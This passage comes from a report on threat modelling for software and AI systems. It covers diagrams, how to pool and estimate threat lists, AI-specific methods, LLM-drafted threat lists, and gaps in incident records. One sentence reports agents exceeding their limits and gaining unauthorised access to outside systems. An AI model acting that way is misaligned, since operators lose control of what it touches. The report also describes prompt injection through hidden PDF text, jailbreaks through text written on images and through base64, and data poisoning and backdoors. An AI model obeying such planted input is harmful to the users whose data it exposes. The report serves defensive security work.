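A shared diagram can at least give analysts the same picture of the system. Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, had 24 master's students examine two similar applications, one with a data flow diagram and one without. The students had the source code and a short description for both, and answered six questions, such as which other services a given service connects to and whether those connections are encrypted.

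With the diagram, they averaged 6.75 out of 9, compared with 4.79 without it, and took about the same time. Their average score doubled on the question about outgoing connections. This matters for threat modelling because an analyst who overlooks a connection can't list the threats to it.

These diagrams were unusually informative. A program had extracted them from the code, labelled security features such as encryption, and linked each item to the lines that proved it. The students answered factual questions about the applications and did not have to think of threats.

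Diagrams may help less when people judge threats that someone else has listed. Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, gave 98 students a mixture of real and fabricated threats. Some students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which parts of a system exchange messages. For them, adding a data flow diagram made no significant difference to how well they judged the threats, although they thought it was more useful. The sequence diagram may already have shown them most of what they needed.

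When teams draw their own diagrams, the level of detail also affects the list. Suppose one team draws the e-mail assistant's PDF reader as a single process, and another splits it into text extraction and summarising. The second team has one more process and one more flow, which add nine pairs to its STRIDE table. Those pairs might help the team notice that hidden text survives extraction, or they might repeat the threats the first team listed for its single process.

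### When to stop and how finely to split

Mbaka and Tuma point out that threat analysis has no "definition of done", an agreed test of when the work is complete. Practitioners recheck their material to convince themselves that they haven't missed anything important. A cautious team may therefore work much longer than a confident one, though the newspaper teams that spent more time did not find more valid threats.

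Sometimes analysts don't decide when to stop. *There are rabbit holes I want to go down* (Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12 interviews with security experts who work on medical devices. The experts described a flexible kind of brainstorming, and the researchers found that thinking through how people use a device helped set priorities. Two teams that started with different uses could run out of time with quite different lists.

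Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, tend to be even less formal. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*. Almost all of them looked for threats in an ad hoc way because it was easy and flexible and took little extra work. Without a table to complete, a developer can stop whenever ideas run out. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Some of the experts whom Jamil and colleagues interviewed updated their threat models only as a formality, to get a system to the next stage of development.

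Teams can also find the same threats but divide them differently. In a comparison of methods by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, two of the methods found threats of sensitive information disclosure in the e-mail assistant, but one placed them at four processes and the other at three outgoing flows. A scorer who matched these threats by category would find complete agreement, while one who matched them by location would find none. Two teams using one method could differ in the same way.

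### Merging personas from 108 students

If teams notice different things, a company could combine their lists. *Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Mead, Spears and colleagues, 2017) describes a test of one way to do this, using personas for a drone-based rescue system. The 108 students worked in teams of three or four, so there were 27 to 36 teams. Mead's slides appear to count 323 valid threats, or roughly 9 to 12 per team. Some of the other entries were not security threats, and some combined several misuse cases.

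The slides show five of the attackers, including a vengeful engineer, a bored pilot and a hacker who wants recognition. All five target the drone that leads the others, and their plans overlap. One would cut off the lead drone's communications and functions, and another would disable it so that the mission fails. A third would crash it into a fire and also create a back door that bypasses flying restrictions, which a stricter scorer would count as two threats. Merging therefore involves splitting some entries as well as removing duplicates.

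The researchers used machine learning and visual displays to help merge the threats. They identified drone-specific concepts, worked out what each attack targeted, and mapped how the attacks would work. They then combined the threats into new personas and checked for repeats.

The study was a proof of concept with one system, and Mead acknowledges that nobody evaluated the worked example quantitatively. The study offers a way to merge many lists but doesn't show how many real threats in the merged list a typical team would have missed.

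### What pooling could gain

A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible gain. Suppose each team has a 0.36 chance of finding any given threat, the average recall that Scandariato and colleagues measured, and that teams succeed or fail independently. The chance that one team misses a threat is 0.64, so the chance that all of k teams miss it is 0.64^k. The share that at least one team finds is

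1 − 0.64^k

Three teams would find 74% of the threats and five would find 89%.

This assumes that all threats are equally easy to find. Suppose instead that a system has 40 easy threats, which each team finds with probability 0.75, and 60 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.10. One team still finds 36 on average (30 easy and 6 hard), but additional teams help much less.

| Number of teams | Found out of 100, all equally easy | Found out of 100, 40 easy and 60 hard |
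|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 59 | 49 |
| 3 | 74 | 56 |
| 5 | 89 | 65 |
| 10 | 99 | 79 |

Adding teams brings smaller gains because each new team mostly finds the easy threats again. After three teams, fewer than one easy threat is left to find on average, but about 44 hard ones remain. If nobody on any team has heard of prompt injection, the chance of finding it may be close to zero, and adding more teams who haven't heard of it won't help.

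Pooling the teams' lists also combines their false positives. At the newspaper teams' average precision of 0.81, a team with 36 valid threats would have about 8 invalid ones. If no two teams made the same mistake, five teams would have about 42 invalid entries alongside their 65 valid ones, and precision would fall to about 0.60. Five teams working 25 hours each would take 125 hours, plus the time to merge the lists.

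### Estimating what every team missed

The estimates for the truck maker and the self-driving firm came from the overlap between two lists. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In general, if team A finds a valid threats, team B finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = a × b / m

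If all 100 threats in the example were equally easy to find, two teams with 36 threats each would share about 13, and the formula would correctly estimate a total of about 100. If some threats were easy to find and others hard, the teams would share about 23, nearly all of them easy, and the formula would estimate a total of only 56. The teams would have found 49 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed 7 threats when they had missed 51.

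More lists allow a better estimate. If many threats appear on only one list, there are probably others that appear on none. Ecologists use a formula based on this idea. With k lists, f₁ threats on exactly one list and f₂ on exactly two, the number missing from all of them is at least about

((k − 1) / k) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

In the mixed example, about 20 threats would appear on exactly one of the five teams' lists and 8 on exactly two. These counts give an estimate of about 20 missed threats, which is still below the true figure of 35 but high enough to show the company that many are missing.

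Both formulas depend on how the scorer matches entries. If two teams in the mixed example worded 10 of their 23 shared threats so differently that the scorer failed to match them, the apparent overlap would fall to 13 and the estimate would rise to 100, which matches the true total only by coincidence.

### When security and machine learning knowledge are separate

In AI projects, one group may know how attackers break into databases while another knows how a model responds to hostile text. The company behind the e-mail assistant had a similar gap in knowledge. One of its developers told Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues that prompt injection was "a real eye-opener", and developers asked for checklists and a short training session on generative AI security.

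Suppose a system has 50 ordinary threats and 50 specific to AI. A security group finds 62% of the ordinary threats and 10% of the AI threats, and a machine learning group does the reverse. Either group alone finds 36 threats. Two security groups together find about 52, while one group of each kind finds about 66.

With such different groups, however, the overlap estimate is far too high. The security group and the machine learning group would share only about 6 threats, so the formula would give a total of about 210 instead of 100. Two security groups would share about 20 threats, and the formula would give 66, which is too low mainly because both groups miss the same AI threats. A company should therefore pool lists from people with different knowledge, but it can't rely on the overlap between those lists to estimate how many threats are missing.

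Pooling separate lists may also miss threats that require both kinds of knowledge. In the e-mail assistant, a machine learning specialist may know that a hidden line in a PDF can redirect the model, while a database engineer knows that the report writer can open every customer's records. Someone would need both facts to see that a PDF could lead to a leak of any customer's records. The two groups could write their own lists, so that neither group's ideas crowd out the other's, and then go through the combined list together. They should also check each other's assumptions, such as the engineer's belief that the model treats customer records only as data.

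The newspaper and persona experiments used students on computing or information security courses, so they don't show whether a mixed team would do better. The mixed team in *SecMLOps* is a single example, so it can't show what the mixture contributed. Mead proposed recording how many issues each type of participant raises, which would be an easy way for a company to start.

To test this properly, researchers would give the same AI system to security teams, machine learning teams and mixed teams, all of equal size. Security and machine learning specialists would both need to help write the reference list, so that it did not favour either group.

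## How well do the methods work on AI systems?

Researchers have run few direct tests of threat modelling on AI systems. In those tests, methods that used a catalogue of AI attacks found well-known threats such as prompt injection but missed several other kinds of threat. Nobody fully counted the false alarms. Researchers can also compare threat lists with past attacks, although records of those attacks are patchy.

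### Three methods on the e-mail assistant

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues narrowed 337 papers from a literature search down to eight and chose three methods to apply to the e-mail assistant: ADMIn, ThreatFinderAI and the AI-as-a-Service (AIaaS) framework, which is based on STRIDE. The researchers did the analysis themselves, so the results don't show what the company's developers would have found with the same methods.

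The analysis covered the four model-assisted processes and their five incoming and six outgoing flows. The table shows where each method found threats, sorted by category in the OWASP top ten current at the time.

| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 outgoing flows | 4 processes, 3 outgoing flows |
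| Supply chain | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 4 processes, 5 incoming flows | 5 incoming flows, 3 outgoing flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Weaknesses in document retrieval | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
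| Unbounded consumption of computing power | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI each covered four of the nine applicable OWASP categories, and AIaaS covered three. All three methods missed the same five, so using them together would have covered no more categories than ThreatFinderAI alone. The four covered categories are also in OWASP's 2026 list, so scoring against that newer edition would change little.

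Misinformation is often accidental, so a list of deliberate attacks could reasonably leave it out. The other gaps are harder to justify, because the company rents its model from a supplier and sends the model's output to customers. Excessive agency is the most serious omission. Two of the methods found prompt injection, but none found that the report writer can access other customers' records, a permission the company could remove.

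A single clear match was enough to count a category as covered, so covering four of the nine categories does not mean a recall of 44%. Leaving out doubtful matches may have made the methods look slightly worse than they are.

The seven developers who read the results rated each method on seven points, such as whether it identified important threats and how much effort it would take to use regularly. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. AIaaS scored higher than ADMIn for identifying important threats, even though AIaaS had missed prompt injection and the developers had seen the coverage results. This may be because much of ADMIn concerns attacks on a company's own models, and this company has none. With only seven people, the difference could also be chance. Either way, developers' approval of a method isn't evidence of its coverage.

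The developers also said they would be more likely to adopt a method that added threats to their existing task tracker and gave each threat a clear owner.

### Applications with known flaws

Security trainers build some applications with deliberate flaws for students to find. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used the known flaws in two of these applications as reference lists. AzureGoat is a web application on Microsoft's cloud with 7 known flaws. VulnBank is a banking application with 63, of which 10 concern its AI customer support.

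One study compared the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram automatically, with the researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model (GPT-5 in this study, now an old model). Both tools received an architecture diagram, a data flow diagram and a description, but not the list of flaws used to score them. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one of the threats a tool listed described the flaw or the condition that made it exploitable.

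| Tool | AzureGoat (7 flaws) | VulnBank (63 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool | 4 | 35 |
| ThreMoLIA, basic input | 7 | 46 |
| ThreMoLIA, with extra documentation | Not tested | 54 |
| ThreMoLIA, with still more documentation | Not tested | 52 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two lists merged | Not tested | 58 |

Microsoft's tool found all the flaws in VulnBank's session management and in the part that runs in the user's browser, but none of the 10 AI flaws. This is unsurprising, since von der Assen and colleagues had already noted that no popular threat modelling tool focused on AI.

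Missing AI knowledge explains less than half of the difference between the tools. Of the 23 extra flaws that ThreMoLIA found, 10 concerned AI and 13 were ordinary flaws that a STRIDE tool might be expected to find. Without the AI flaws, Microsoft's tool covered 35 of 53 flaws (66%) and ThreMoLIA's merged list covered 48 (91%).

The two lists that were merged also allow a rare check of the overlap formula, because the true total is known. If merging simply combined the lists, they shared 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 flaws. The formula then estimates a total of 54 × 52 / 48, or about 58.5 flaws. A team relying on this estimate would think the merged list of 58 was practically complete, but it was missing five flaws. The same language model produced both lists, and it probably tended to miss some of the same flaws each time.

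The test's main weakness is that it ignored false positives. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if nobody planted a matching flaw, and that there is no upper limit on the number of valid threats. That is a good reason not to count every unmatched threat as an error, but ignoring them all means that ThreMoLIA would have scored 58 whether it listed 100 threats or 1,000, and a developer would much rather read the shorter list. ThreMoLIA did remove threats it classified as invented, but it was checking its own output.

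GPT-5 may also have seen the applications during training, since both are public. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model could still recognise their designs. Somebody already knew about the planted flaws, so the test can't show whether either tool would find a new kind of attack.

### Non-specialists with a catalogue

Von der Assen and colleagues tested whether people without security training could use the ThreatFinderAI tool to reproduce experts' threat list for a healthcare platform, which was used to share clinical data and train models on that data. Four experts, two in conventional security, one in AI security and one in data science, searched industry reports and research papers by hand and listed 44 threats. Seven participants then watched a video tutorial, studied the platform and made their own lists with the tool.

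The experts judged that four of the seven people had found all the relevant threats. Two of them had master's degrees in data science and one had a degree in software systems. The fourth was a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, who found it hard to identify the system's assets.

The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list, so a user could have achieved perfect recall by accepting every suggestion without understanding any of them. If the other 52 were all irrelevant, that user's precision would have been 44 / 96, or 0.46. The true figure could be higher, since some of the 52 may have been valid threats that the experts missed or described more broadly.

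Participants had to discard the less relevant suggestions themselves, but von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many the participants wrongly kept. The experiment shows that a catalogue can supply threats its users have never heard of, but it provides little evidence about whether they can tell which threats apply to their system.

The tool was also only moderately easy to use. Participants rated its usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with scores ranging from 45 from a lawyer to 85 from one of the software graduates.

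### Attacks in research papers and attacks in practice

A threat list can also be checked against real attacks. Much of the research on learned models concerns evasion using gradients. A gradient shows how a slight change to each part of the input would affect a model's output. An attacker who can calculate it knows which pixels of an image to alter, and in which direction, to make the model misjudge the image.

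Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident in which an attacker had computed gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, a learned model that recognises fake websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found that attackers had used decades-old tricks, such as cropping images or stretching a company's logo.

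These attackers evaded a learned model, so a threat list with the entry "evasion" would have been right. But if the entry had specified gradient-based attacks, the company might have spent a lot of money protecting the model against tiny pixel changes while a stretched logo still got through.

Attackers also spend time and money that researchers rarely measure. Papers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries sent to the model. In a 2021 competition to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. An attacker who is paid by results might well prefer the faster method. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning models, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and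 found only three that gave a cost in money.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that real attackers don't have the gradients of the models used to detect network intruders, and usually can't query the detection system. It also states that there is no concrete evidence of an attacker using gradients to escape detection, but this claim comes from earlier work, not a new search for incidents.

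Simple methods also work well on newer systems. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of a Microsoft team that attacks the company's own products before criminals do. The team found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one test, a model that reads both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on an image. These tests show which attacks work, but not which ones criminals use. Still, criminals have little reason to use gradient-based methods if writing text on an image is enough.

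The situation was similar for agents in September 2026. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, reports that incidents involving AI are increasing, but that documented attacks on working AI systems are still few compared with the large academic literature. Attackers mostly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers. Compromised suppliers are one of the categories that all three methods missed in the e-mail assistant.

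Unlike gradient-based evasion, prompt injection takes almost no effort to try, and people already plant it on real websites. A team that sets priorities from incident records should therefore consider how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it appears.

### Which attacks do outsiders have the access to try?

One reason for the lack of incidents may be that outsiders can't get the access they would need to attack a system. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Each described one project, including whether outsiders could see its training data, model and outputs, or submit inputs.

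| Attack | Access an outsider needs | Share of participants who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model, and permission to submit inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model | Permission to submit inputs | 34.6% |
| Backdoor planted through training data | The training data, and permission to submit inputs | 4.7% |
| Model extraction, or testing whether a record was in the training data | Permission to submit inputs and see outputs | About 35% to 37% |
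| Inferring general facts about the training data from the weights | The weights | 4.8% |

Every attack was possible in some projects, but attacks that require access to the model or its training data rarely were. A quarter of participants gave outsiders no access of any kind.

Researchers also tended to assume query limits that few companies set. Eight of 11 attacks in one group of evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. However, these attacks also work on systems with higher limits, and about 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries.

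The low figure for backdoors could also be falsely reassuring. Among participants who kept their training data closed to outsiders, about two in five had taken at least some of it from public sources, where an attacker could alter it before the company collected it. Nearly half of all participants also adapted models from other organisations, so a supplier could pass on a backdoor even if no attacker touched the company's own data.

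The survey is from 2023 and excluded people who only used products such as ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about companies like the one that owns the e-mail assistant. Anyone can send that system an e-mail, and customers get a report back. Grosse and colleagues also warn that participants could report only the access they knew about, and that the results reflect a single point in time.

### Gaps in the records

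Catalogues of real attacks include some that nobody carried out for gain. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined the cases in MITRE ATLAS and other well-known examples, and found that in some of them academics had attacked a real product or simulated an attack without malice. These cases show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone would want to carry it out. A team that counts ATLAS cases to estimate likelihood should therefore separate demonstrations from malicious attacks.

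ATLAS also has gaps. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 93 threats to learned models: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. ATLAS did not yet cover several of them, including ways to steal commercial language models by querying them. A language model extracted much of the material from the papers, so the list may contain errors, but it suggests that a team using only ATLAS would miss some published attacks.

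Foundjem and colleagues also examined 854 collections of machine-learning code. The most common flaws were familiar, such as failing to check input and writing more data into memory than there is room for.

According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. The paper also says that attacks on learned models are much more common than many practitioners realise. If so, neither group's concerns are a reliable guide to what attackers are doing.

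### Incidents that AI threat lists can miss

Some of the problems Microsoft's testers found would not be on a list of AI attacks. One video-processing product used an old version of a common video program. An attacker could upload a specially made file to get the server to send requests to internal systems that outsiders can't reach. Microsoft updated the program and isolated it from the network. The attack didn't involve the model, so a team that examined only the model-assisted parts of a system, as in the test of the three methods, could easily miss it. A full STRIDE analysis would at least have prompted questions about the video program.

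Bullwinkel and colleagues also mention an attack on the encrypted replies of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Encryption left the length of each token visible, and researchers could use the lengths to reconstruct the text accurately. Shostack's tree for information disclosure includes what an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted messages, so STRIDE covers this kind of threat. But an analyst would also have to know that language models send their replies a token at a time and realise that doing so could reveal the words.

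Other incidents have no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues cite recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. OWASP's top ten for agents includes "rogue agents", so specialists had foreseen the general problem. A team that lists only deliberate attacks would leave such incidents to safety engineers, even though the victims would still have suffered a break-in. The two groups should at least agree on who checks what an agent can reach.

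An incident can also happen when every part works as intended, and a reviewer who checked each part separately would find nothing wrong. Agents choose tools, data sources and other agents as they run, so the combination that causes harm may never have existed during testing.

None of these studies compares a threat list written before launch with what later happened to the same system, so it is hard to say how many incidents nobody foresaw. NIST recommends a similar comparison for misuse, and a company could do the same for attacks by keeping its old lists and checking each new incident against them.

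### Why a lack of incidents doesn't prove a false alarm

Incident databases contain neither false positives nor threats that apply to a system but that nobody has carried out yet, so a threat's absence from them does not show that it is a false positive.

Many attacks leave little trace. An attacker can test whether a record was in the training data by sending ordinary queries, and a poisoned model can behave normally until its trigger appears. Even when a company notices that an altered image has fooled its model, it may not be able to tell from the image whether the attacker used gradients or just guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

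Companies may also delete logs too soon. The EU's AI Act requires them to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants malicious data gradually may go unnoticed for longer.

People who notice a problem may have nowhere to report it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reviewed the policies of 264 AI companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned AI problems. Companies also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Google rejected them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that complete prevention may be impossible. Ten policies accepted reports of prompt injection, and four excluded them.

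Legal duties won't fill all these gaps. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems only when there has been harm, so a company that discovers a successful prompt injection before any harm occurs may have nothing to report under that rule. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) found in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* that the collection of AI security incidents lacked practical standards, so two databases may record the same event differently.

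A simple calculation shows how much can go missing. Suppose ten companies suffer the same kind of attack in a year. If 30% of victims notice and 20% of those report it publicly, each attack has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% chance of reaching a database. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the ten appears is

0.94^10 ≈ 0.54

So a database would more likely than not contain no trace of an attack that had succeeded ten times.

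A lack of reported attacks can still be useful evidence if the attack would be hard to miss. For example, a company will probably notice if someone runs up a huge computing bill. If thousands of companies had been vulnerable to this attack for years and none had reported it, a team could reasonably give it a low priority. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence about backdoors, because they are harder to notice.

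Attackers' preferences can change too. If phishing gets them into a company today, they don't need to poison its model. Poisoning could become worthwhile if the company improves its protection against phishing or a free tool makes poisoning easier. A team can lower the priority of a threat without deleting it, and note what would make it more serious. For the e-mail assistant, an entry might read: "Evasion using the model's weights: low priority, because outsiders can't get them. Review if we switch to a model that anyone can download."

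### When to redo the list

There is no good evidence for reviewing a threat list at a fixed interval, such as once a year. Some changes to an AI system can make entries out of date the same day, while other entries may stay valid for years. A company therefore needs to know which entries to review after which changes.

| Change to the e-mail assistant | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new or updated model | Threats whose safeguards depend on the model's behaviour, and new kinds of input it can read |
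| A new tool or permission | New data flows, and what the tool makes possible together with each existing tool |
| A reworded system prompt | Tests for prompt injection and jailbreaks, and anything confidential in the prompt |
| A new data source or memory | Who can write to it, and which processes read it |
| A new safeguard | Whether it still allows the attack in another form, and what the safeguard itself can access |
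| A new incident or catalogue edition | Whether the new attack applies, including to parts that have not changed |

A new model can make a threat real without changing the diagram. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may be unable to decode it, so instructions hidden in base64 would have no effect and a team could rightly leave them off the list. A larger model may decode and follow them. Larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were also generally better at following users' instructions, which makes a model more useful but can make it easier to jailbreak.

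If the supplier updates the model without changing its name, the company that owns the e-mail assistant may not know there is anything to review. The company can ask for advance notice of updates, or use a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and regularly repeat a small set of tests. It should run each test several times and compare success rates, because a single result could be chance.

Reviewers need to check a new tool both on its own and in combination with the agent's other tools. If an agent has ten tools, an eleventh creates ten new pairs. A tool that looks up customers may be safe while the agent can write only to a log, but adding an e-mail tool could let an attacker get customers' data out. A reviewer who checked only the e-mail tool's own security would miss this. The list should cover every combination that the agent's permissions allow, including those that nobody has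 used yet.

Changes to the system prompt are easy to overlook because they look like editing, but the wording can be part of a safeguard. For example, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz put labels around customers' e-mails, and an editor who removed such labels to shorten the prompt might weaken the protection without changing any code.

Safeguards can also create new threats. If the company adds a second model to inspect incoming e-mails, that model also reads customers' data, so it needs its own place on the diagram. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attacking and fixing a system because one fix may introduce another problem, and they conclude that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

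Good records make each review shorter. Pustozerova and colleagues want incident reports to include the versions of an agent's tools and data, its permissions and the tools it used. A team could record most of this alongside its threat list from the start, then compare the agent's logs with the diagram. The company can remove any permission the agent never uses. If the logs show a data flow that isn't on the diagram, the team has a reason to reopen the list immediately.

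A team that makes a new list should keep the old one and merge the two. In the VulnBank test, the application stayed the same while ThreMoLIA received more documentation. Assuming again that merging combined the lists, the second list included four flaws that were missing from the first, but it omitted six that the first had included. A company that kept only the second list might have wrongly assumed that somebody had fixed those six.

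## Can language models write the threat list?

A language model can draft a threat list in minutes, and many of the threats on it are usually valid. ThreMoLIA is one of several tools that do this, and its merged lists covered 58 of the 63 known flaws in VulnBank. In other tests, such tools missed threats that experts had found and listed some that could not happen. Related security tools gave different answers when researchers ran them again. None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may score higher.

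### From a description to a list

*Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the bank JPMorgan Chase built for its own threat modellers. The tool works in two stages. First, a language model reads a diagram of the system and describes its parts, entry points, data flows and security boundaries. It then condenses this description, picks out the most important features and lists the components to analyse. The user can correct each result before the next step, which matters because every later prompt builds on it. If the model overlooked the arrow from the e-mail assistant's customer records to its report writer, the later prompts might omit that connection.

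In the second stage, the user gives the model a role, such as an experienced threat modeller or a cloud security analyst, and the model lists threats from that point of view. The user then gives further prompts for the model to assign each threat to one or more STRIDE types and mark whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. The result is a table with one threat per row.

Auspex lists threats first and labels them with STRIDE categories afterwards, whereas a team with a checklist starts from the categories. If the finished table has no entry for a pair such as "tampering, customer profiles", a reader can't tell whether the model considered the pair and found nothing or never considered it.

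Some tools also look up material and add it to the prompt, so the threat list can include attacks that weren't in the model's training data. AegisShield, by Grofsky (2025), draws on the US National Vulnerability Database and a feed of reports on current attacks. The open-source tool STRIDE-GPT relies on short prompts, but its package page, *STRIDE GPT*, offers a guide to adding a company's own security controls and standards. Adding these could stop the tool from listing threats that the company already prevents.

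Many tools end by checking the proposed threats. PILLAR, a tool for privacy threats, can use one model to judge whether each threat applies and explain why, or have several models discuss the threat from different points of view before another makes the final judgement. *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling* (Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2026) found that such discussions can produce more accurate and complete results than a single model. It also found that models running on a company's own computers could do about as well as those in the cloud, which is useful because a list of unfixed weaknesses is sensitive. ASTRIDE, by Bandara and colleagues, uses OpenAI's gpt-oss to merge the threats at the end. Checks like these can remove bad entries but are unlikely to add a threat that no model proposed.

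The usefulness of a language model for listing threats depends on whether it finds threats that people miss, whether it invents threats, and whether repeated runs agree. A good result on one of these is only weak evidence of a good result on the others.

### Finding threats that people miss

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six tools on two systems that identify people by biometric data, such as a face or fingerprint. It compared 56 generated threat models with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The generated threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were especially weak at finding expert-level threats. Prompting and the model's reasoning ability contributed about equally to the differences between tools, so a company might gain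 as much from better prompts as from a newer model.

A program matched the threats in this benchmark by turning each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and comparing the lists. This makes it practical to compare 56 threat models, but the program could match "a customer opens another customer's report" with "a customer opens their own report" because the wording is so similar, although only the first is a threat. A valid threat that no human had listed would also look like a poor match, so this kind of score can't show whether a tool found something that people missed.

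*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* comes closer to answering that question. It tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list, though their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. Plausible threats may not be valid, but the result suggests that even these older models could add something to a human list.

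A more recent test produced no additions. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol protects a digital authorisation from changes once the user has signed it, but doesn't protect the information the agent uses to prepare it. In one attack the researchers demonstrated, a user wants a camera for no more than $50, and the merchant's catalogue says that checkout may require up to $80. The agent prepares an authorisation for $80, the user approves it, and the merchant charges the full amount with every signature valid.

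The researchers used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to the protocol. They then ran STRIDE-GPT with OpenAI's gpt-5.3 once for each of five system setups and compared the resulting 124 entries with the catalogue. A full match had to cover the affected part, the attacker's action, the effect and any relevant conditions. A partial match covered the main failure and its effect but missed at least one detail specific to the protocol.

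| What the attack corrupts | Full match | Partial match | No match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the authorisation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| The authority to sign | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Trust in software, suppliers and other agents | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Links between the stages of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Records of who was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 48 |

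STRIDE-GPT matched 32 of the 48 threats (67%) at least partly, but only 19 (40%) fully. It did best on attacks against the authority to sign, such as stealing a signing key, which fit easily under spoofing. It did worst on missing or misleading records, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six types.

All 124 entries matched something in the catalogue, so the tool found no threat that the researchers had missed. This may be because the catalogue was thorough, as the researchers had studied the protocol in detail. A company's developers might never have considered many of the 32 threats, so the tool could still help them a great deal. The comparison may also overstate the tool's ability, because the tool's input used the same transaction stages and security properties as the catalogue.

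### Letting a language model mark the answers

Matching 124 entries with 48 threats by hand means considering almost 6,000 pairs, so Aviv and colleagues had another model, gpt-5.5, propose the matches. They checked all 32 threats that it had matched and changed one verdict, from a full match to a partial one. They did not check the other 16 threats for matches that gpt-5.5 had missed. Two outside specialists examined those 16, but only to decide whether they were valid threats that no matched entry already covered. Both judged 15 to be valid and distinct, and they initially disagreed about the last one but then agreed that it was too.

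The check therefore removed one kind of error and left the other. If the judge recognises a share s of the real matches and people remove all the false ones, then

true matches = confirmed matches / s

If gpt-5.5 recognised 90% of the real matches, for example, the true number of matches would be 32 / 0.9, or about 36 of 48, and coverage would be 74% instead of 67%. Nobody measured the share of real matches it recognised (s). A second person could estimate s by searching all 124 entries for a few of the 16 unmatched threats.

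Without human checks, errors in both directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose a tool found 30 of 48 threats, but the judge overlooks 6 of them and wrongly credits 6 others. The total is still 30, but a quarter of the verdicts are wrong, and a developer who relied on them would misjudge which threats the tool had missed.

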